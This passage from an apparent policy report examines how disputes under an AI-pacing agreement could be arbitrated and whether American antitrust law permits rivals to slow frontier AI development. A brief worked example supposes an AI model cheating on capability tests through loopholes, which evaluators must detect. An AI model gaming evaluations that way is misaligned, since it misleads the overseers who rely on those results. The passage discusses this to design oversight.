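| Arbitration | 5 to 15 days for an emergency order; nominally 6 months for a final award | Depends on who sits | Private if the parties agree | Courts in more than 170 countries can enforce final awards |
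| Court | Days for an emergency order, often years for a trial | Usually relies on expert witnesses | Mostly public, though a judge can seal secrets | Fines and court orders |
| Government agency | Set by law; the foreign-investment committee CFIUS has 45 days plus up to 45 more for an investigation | Varies | Usually protects trade secrets | Legal orders, which companies can challenge in court |

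The emergency limits come from two arbitration bodies. Once an emergency arbitrator receives the case, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's 2023 rules allow five days for a decision, and the International Chamber of Commerce's 2021 rules allow 15. Both bodies set a six-month limit for a final award but can extend it, and complex cases often take much longer. Six months is more than twice the interval between the two Astra models. At the Olympic Games, where a ruling is of little use after the race, a special arbitration panel normally decides within 24 hours.

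In expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to answer a particular question and agree to accept the answer. The specialist can investigate without holding a formal hearing. This would suit a dispute over whether a training run used more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations, but not one over whether a company had taken reasonable care. An arbitrator, who hears both sides and rules much as a judge would, is a better choice for that.

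Arbitration's main advantage is that an international treaty, the New York Convention, requires courts in most countries to enforce final awards. It is less clear how far the treaty covers emergency orders, and it generally does not cover an expert's determination. A court can act against a company that ignores its order, but a judge without technical training may struggle to decide whether a model cheated. A government agency could have both technical staff and legal authority if Congress gave one the job.

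### A quick ruling and a slower review

English construction law is a useful precedent. Builders used to wait years for payment while they argued with their clients. Since the 1990s, either side has been able to take most such disputes to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must obey the decision immediately, but they can reopen the dispute in court or arbitration later.

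AI developers could adopt a faster version in which three technical experts have ten days to issue a provisional ruling, and arbitrators who took no part in that ruling have 60 more to review it. The whole process would take 70 days, just less than the interval between the two Astra models. If a model might cause harm sooner, one expert on call could order a halt within 24 hours.

Suppose the agreement forbids a developer from starting a larger training run once its latest model reaches a 40-hour time horizon. The named evaluator puts company A's model at 34 hours. Company B complains that the evaluator wrongly treated eight solutions as cheating. These numbers are invented, but the dispute could proceed as follows:

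1. On day 0, B files its complaint and A may not start the larger run.
2. By day 2, A and the evaluator give the experts the test records. B does not see them.
3. By day 8, the experts have closed the suspected loopholes and repeated the eight tasks. The model solves six of them honestly, which raises its horizon to 46 hours.
4. On day 10, the experts order A to keep the larger run on hold. A can continue safety research and small experiments. The other members learn the ruling but not the test answers.
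5. A asks for a review, arguing that the new instructions gave hints on two tasks. A second evaluator repeats them with neutral wording and gets 37 hours. On day 60, the arbitrators lift the order.

A has lost 60 days, 50 of them because of the provisional ruling. Whether the experts were still right to order the hold depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If p is the probability that the model is over the limit, D the cost of an unnecessary delay and H the harm from wrongly allowing the run, a hold has the lower expected cost when

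p > D / (D + H).

If a 50-day delay costs $500 million and a forbidden run would do $2 billion of harm, the experts should order a hold when the chance that the model is over the limit exceeds 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 per cent. They should therefore sometimes order a hold even if they think the model is probably under the limit. Taking away a deposit should require much stronger proof and should happen only after the review.

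The low threshold gives a company that has fallen behind a reason to file weak complaints. The members could limit each company to one complaint per test and make it pay into the safety fund if the experts found the complaint baseless. The experts could also dismiss an obviously weak complaint on the first day, before it delayed anyone.

### Who appoints the experts?

If each member picked one expert, the panel could become a meeting of the companies' representatives. Grouping the members into two sides that each pick one expert does not work well either. In the *Dutco* case, one member of a three-company consortium brought an arbitration against the other two. It chose its own arbitrator, but the other two had to share one. France's highest civil court annulled the award in 1992 because the parties had not had equal rights in choosing the tribunal.

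A common list avoids that problem. An outside institution would propose names, each member could strike some off, and three of those left would be chosen at random. If n members can each strike s names, the list needs at least 3 + ns names, or 13 for five members with two strikes each. Finding that many people could be difficult, since many of the best-qualified work for the developers or did so recently. Experts who see an AI developer's secrets should be independent of every member, even though FINRA's hearing panels include people from the industry. They should serve fixed terms and be paid from a common fund, like the evaluators in the remedy based on Gujarat's rules.

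The developers should not be able to block appointments by refusing to agree. The United States blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals court until, in December 2019, the court could no longer hear new cases. If the developers missed the deadline for filling a vacancy, the outside institution should fill it.

### Voting in one's own case

The officials of Valencia's water court step aside when a case concerns their own canal, unlike the company boards that are to review compliance with the White House Accord. In a group of six developers, the accused and the accuser could step aside and leave four to vote. In a group of three, only one would be left, and that company would compete with both.

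The smallest groups should therefore not decide breaches by vote. An independent panel's finding could take effect unless every member, including the company that brought the complaint, voted to reject it. The World Trade Organization uses a similar rule for its panels' reports, so a losing country cannot veto a ruling on its own. Members, including an accused company, could still vote on new thresholds, but no change should apply to a case that had already begun.

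### Hearing people outside the agreement

These rulings would also affect other people. A hospital might depend on a model that the panel was about to restrict. A company such as Hugging Face might have suffered an attack that the developer called an accident. Victims should be able to bring a complaint themselves. Others could send written comments within the ten days and ask to speak at the review.

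The public could not see most of the evidence, so it would need someone with access to argue on its behalf. The American court that authorises intelligence surveillance usually meets in secret, but since 2015 it has been able to call on a list of outside advisers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. A panel settling disputes between AI developers could appoint a public advocate with similar access to evidence and a duty of confidentiality.

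The advocate would also need the right to ask for a review. If the experts wrongly cleared a dangerous model, its developer would have no reason to appeal, and its rivals might stay silent because they hoped for the same treatment later.

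## Would antitrust law allow such an agreement?

American antitrust law would probably not allow rival developers to agree privately to limit how fast they advance. It leaves them more room to share warnings and set minimum safety standards. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Because almost every contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints, and courts use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

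### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". Once a court puts an agreement in this class, it does not consider why the companies made it or whether anyone benefited.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Under *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

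In a coordinated pause, rivals would agree to halt work on new models and hold back releases. Felstead warns that a court might class this as a limit on output, and he quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits automatically. The Court instead used the rule of reason in that case, which concerned limits on how many college football games could appear on television, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. It still struck down the limits under that rule.

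AI developers could argue that they too need to cooperate, because no company can make the field safe by itself. They could add that courts usually treat only familiar practices as automatically illegal, and no court has yet ruled on an AI pause. These arguments might persuade a court to apply the more lenient test, but the developers could still lose under it.

The terms of the agreement also matter. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research promise is much easier to defend, but it does not limit how fast any company develops AI.

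### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous designs. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

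The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, even in a field like engineering, where bad work can kill people. Supporters of pacing come close to making that argument when they say that competition is making AI development too dangerous.

Developers would do better to show that an agreement improves competition. Common safety tests, for instance, could help customers compare models and give companies a reason to compete on safety. But it is hard to see how a cap on training would make the market more competitive.

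Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to engineers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry about years of litigation even if they expect to win.

### Stronger commitments carry more legal risk

Felstead considers voluntary pausing the safest of the versions of coordinated pausing described earlier. Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that decides on its own to pause has not made one. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are harder to defend, since one developer's failed test still stops another developer's work. A formal pausing agreement carries the most risk.

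Separate contracts may protect the companies less than they appear to. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer persuaded toy manufacturers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Each manufacturer dealt with the retailer separately but accepted the restrictions on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another. An AI developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do has a similar structure.

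The same issue arises with OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help. Carrying out the promise could therefore create an agreement to restrict output.

The records needed to enforce an agreement would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed. Signed thresholds, notices of failed tests and inspection reports would show that the companies had agreed and exactly what they had agreed to. Members of a price-fixing cartel can avoid keeping such records, but developers could not verify a cap on computing power without them. If they made the agreement vaguer so that it was harder to challenge in court, it would also be much harder to enforce.

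### Two cases about carmakers

Competition authorities have twice acted against carmakers for jointly slowing a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies had shared patents in what they presented as a joint effort against smog, but the government said they had also agreed that none would install devices before the others.

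According to the government, the carmakers told California in 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers fitted controls to the 1966 models. The case ended later in 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but the decree barred them from agreeing to delay such equipment.

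In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Along with Daimler, they had held technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

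This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, with no price-fixing. The Commission objected to only some of the carmakers' cooperation. They could lawfully agree, for example, on a common filler neck for the AdBlue tank or on quality standards for the fluid.

An AI safety pause would have a different purpose and different beneficiaries, because developers would be holding back models that might endanger the public, while the carmakers held back equipment that protected it. But in both cases, rivals decide together how fast a technology should improve, and customers have to wait for a better product. Regulators would also have to judge whether safety was the real motive, since the American carmakers' joint programme had a public-interest purpose too.

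An AI agreement would slow safety work, and could repeat the carmakers' offence, if it set a level of safety that no member was supposed to exceed or restricted research that makes models both safer and more capable. The agreement should therefore state that its safety standards are minimums and that safety research is exempt from any limit. This would remove one objection to a cap on capabilities, but the cap would still restrict competition.

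An American antitrust exemption would not protect the developers in Europe, where they also sell their models. EU law can permit an agreement that restricts competition if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, includes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves enough competition.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit over the AI slowdown. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) in a federal court in northern California. The four pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable.

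*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other chief executives' supportive replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew the legal risk, citing Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

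The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their subscriptions 5 per cent less valuable for six months. The subscribers would lose a total of $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million. In an antitrust conspiracy, each defendant can be liable for the whole sum.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), their complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Saying that the industry should slow down is not a promise to do so, and nobody's reply to the essay set a limit or a date. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new frontier models in November. But the plaintiffs could cite the companies' joint work on a standards body, and they could demand internal messages if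 the case survives a motion to dismiss.

Public statements can lead to antitrust charges even without an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

On 8 November, the Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the suit over the slowdown as new. The press had reported no ruling by early December.

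### What officials, companies and critics want

The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman was willing to proceed without one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

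Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies want to keep newcomers out. A legal analysis published by Mondaq also gives the views of three other current and former officials. Stanley Woodward, who has been running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks existing law can accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws have no AI exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the Antitrust Division, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

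Kanter and Woodward may well be right about sharing warnings or testing models together, but neither remark establishes that antitrust law would let rivals agree to slow down. Kanter also said AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Cohere's chief executive had already made the cartel accusation, and a slowdown could benefit the leading developers at their customers' expense. That is a good reason not to let the executives set the terms alone, though it doesn't prove that they are insincere.

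Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One said that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition after the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*.

### Which subjects are riskiest?

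Mondaq's analysis distinguishes technical warnings from discussions of capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation. The table extends that distinction to agreements developers might make. Its ratings are rough judgements about private agreements under current American law.

| Subject of the agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, attack methods and incident reports | Low | Technical warnings need not reveal prices or business plans |
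| Safety research and testing methods | Low | Each company still decides what to build and when |
| Minimum safety standards | Low to moderate | Standards can shut out smaller rivals |
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Moderate | Rivals may learn one another's capabilities and plans |
| Exchanging training budgets or release dates | High | The information makes it easier to restrict output together |
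| A fixed delay before every release | High | Customers wait longer for new products |
| A pause after a failed test | High | One company's result stops another's work |
| A cap on training, or a wait before using models for research | Very high | The purpose is to limit how fast rivals improve |
| Prices or the division of customers | Automatically illegal | No safety purpose requires it |

A neutral body that tells rivals only whether each company passed would make it safer to exchange information, but the underlying limit could still be unlawful. Expelling a member could also raise the risk of a boycott claim, even when the agreement covers a low-risk subject.

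### What existing law can offer

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government in time, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss. In the example above, damages would fall from $900 million to $300 million. The Act suits a joint safety laboratory, but it excludes agreements that restrict output and most that limit a member's other research.

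The Act also gives similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The planned Standards Authority might qualify if its three founders shared control with others. However, this protection covers only the organisation, not the companies that take part in it.

Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, both often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

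General guidance would help companies that cannot wait for a review. In 2014 the two agencies said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. A similar statement could cover information about AI incidents, dangerous capabilities and the copying of models by distillation. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The 2014 statement would be a poor model for a pacing agreement because it covered technical information, not limits on output.

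The agencies could also include AI safety in their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported. In September, Woodward said the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety.

*Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Justice Department announced different guidance, on how prosecutors evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Press accounts of the guidance don't mention agreements between rivals.

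Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for the first few rows of the table. But neither guidance nor a business review would stop customers from suing, and state attorneys general do not have to follow federal policy.

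### The proposed exemption

Only Congress can remove the risk of federal antitrust lawsuits by private plaintiffs. In 2015, after the 2014 statement on cyber threats, it passed a law that exempted sharing information about such threats from antitrust liability. That law will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

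The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would go further by letting companies both share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, development, use or release of models. The risks include help with building weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers. A cap on training or a waiting period could qualify if it addressed one of these risks.

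The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The department could still ask a court to stop the delay if it was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

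Under that test of purpose, if a developer's emails described a pause as necessary for safety but also welcomed the chance to save $500 million on computing, a court would have to decide whether saving money was an insubstantial part of the purpose. A company might not want to risk triple damages on that decision.

The bill also lacks some safeguards for the public. An agreement would not need the department's approval or a fixed end date, and the department would have to keep companies' notices secret. The bill's protection for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing and boycotts, but its protection for joint delays has no such clause. The bill also doesn't specify whether the exemption would cover penalties such as expulsion or a forfeited deposit. Congress could require public notices, expiry dates and a review independent of the companies.

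Just Security's article calls abuse highly unlikely, but it was written by people who helped develop the proposal. Its argument that a statute would give companies more certainty than guidance is stronger. An exemption would also remove one obstacle to enforcing a pacing contract, since courts do not enforce illegal agreements.

The bill has made little progress. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no action on the House version since it went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but the Senate had not begun debating that bill by early November. Unless Congress enacts the exemption before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

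### Supervised immunity or a legal duty

Rivals can sometimes limit output lawfully if a government adopts and supervises the limit. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that made raisin growers hold back part of their crop, because the state had imposed it. Later cases require a state to have a clear policy of replacing competition and to supervise the programme actively.

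Government status does not by itself exempt a body from antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because the state was not actively supervising it. A pacing body controlled by AI developers would face the same problem unless officials reviewed its decisions and could overturn them.

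Federal regulation can also displace antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let brokers charge fixed commissions because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power over those rates. The planned Standards Authority has no such regulator above it. In July the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on FINRA (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but immunity would depend on the powers Congress gave the watchdog.

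Informal encouragement from the White House would not be enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Court held that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. The White House Accord therefore does not authorise its signatories to agree on a slower pace, even though Trump signed it.

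The simplest legal solution would be a statute that imposes the limit directly. Felstead notes that obeying a legal duty is plainly not a conspiracy. If Congress required the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, every developer could comply without promising its rivals anything. Developers would still need protection from antitrust law for a private agreement to wait longer.

Several AI safety bills are pending in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act outlined a revision that would preserve stricter state laws. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any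 law uncertain.

Developers can lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court held in the *Noerr* case (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from petitioning the government jointly, even for a law that would restrict competition. But the ruling protects only their petition, so they could not agree to slow down while they waited for Congress to act.
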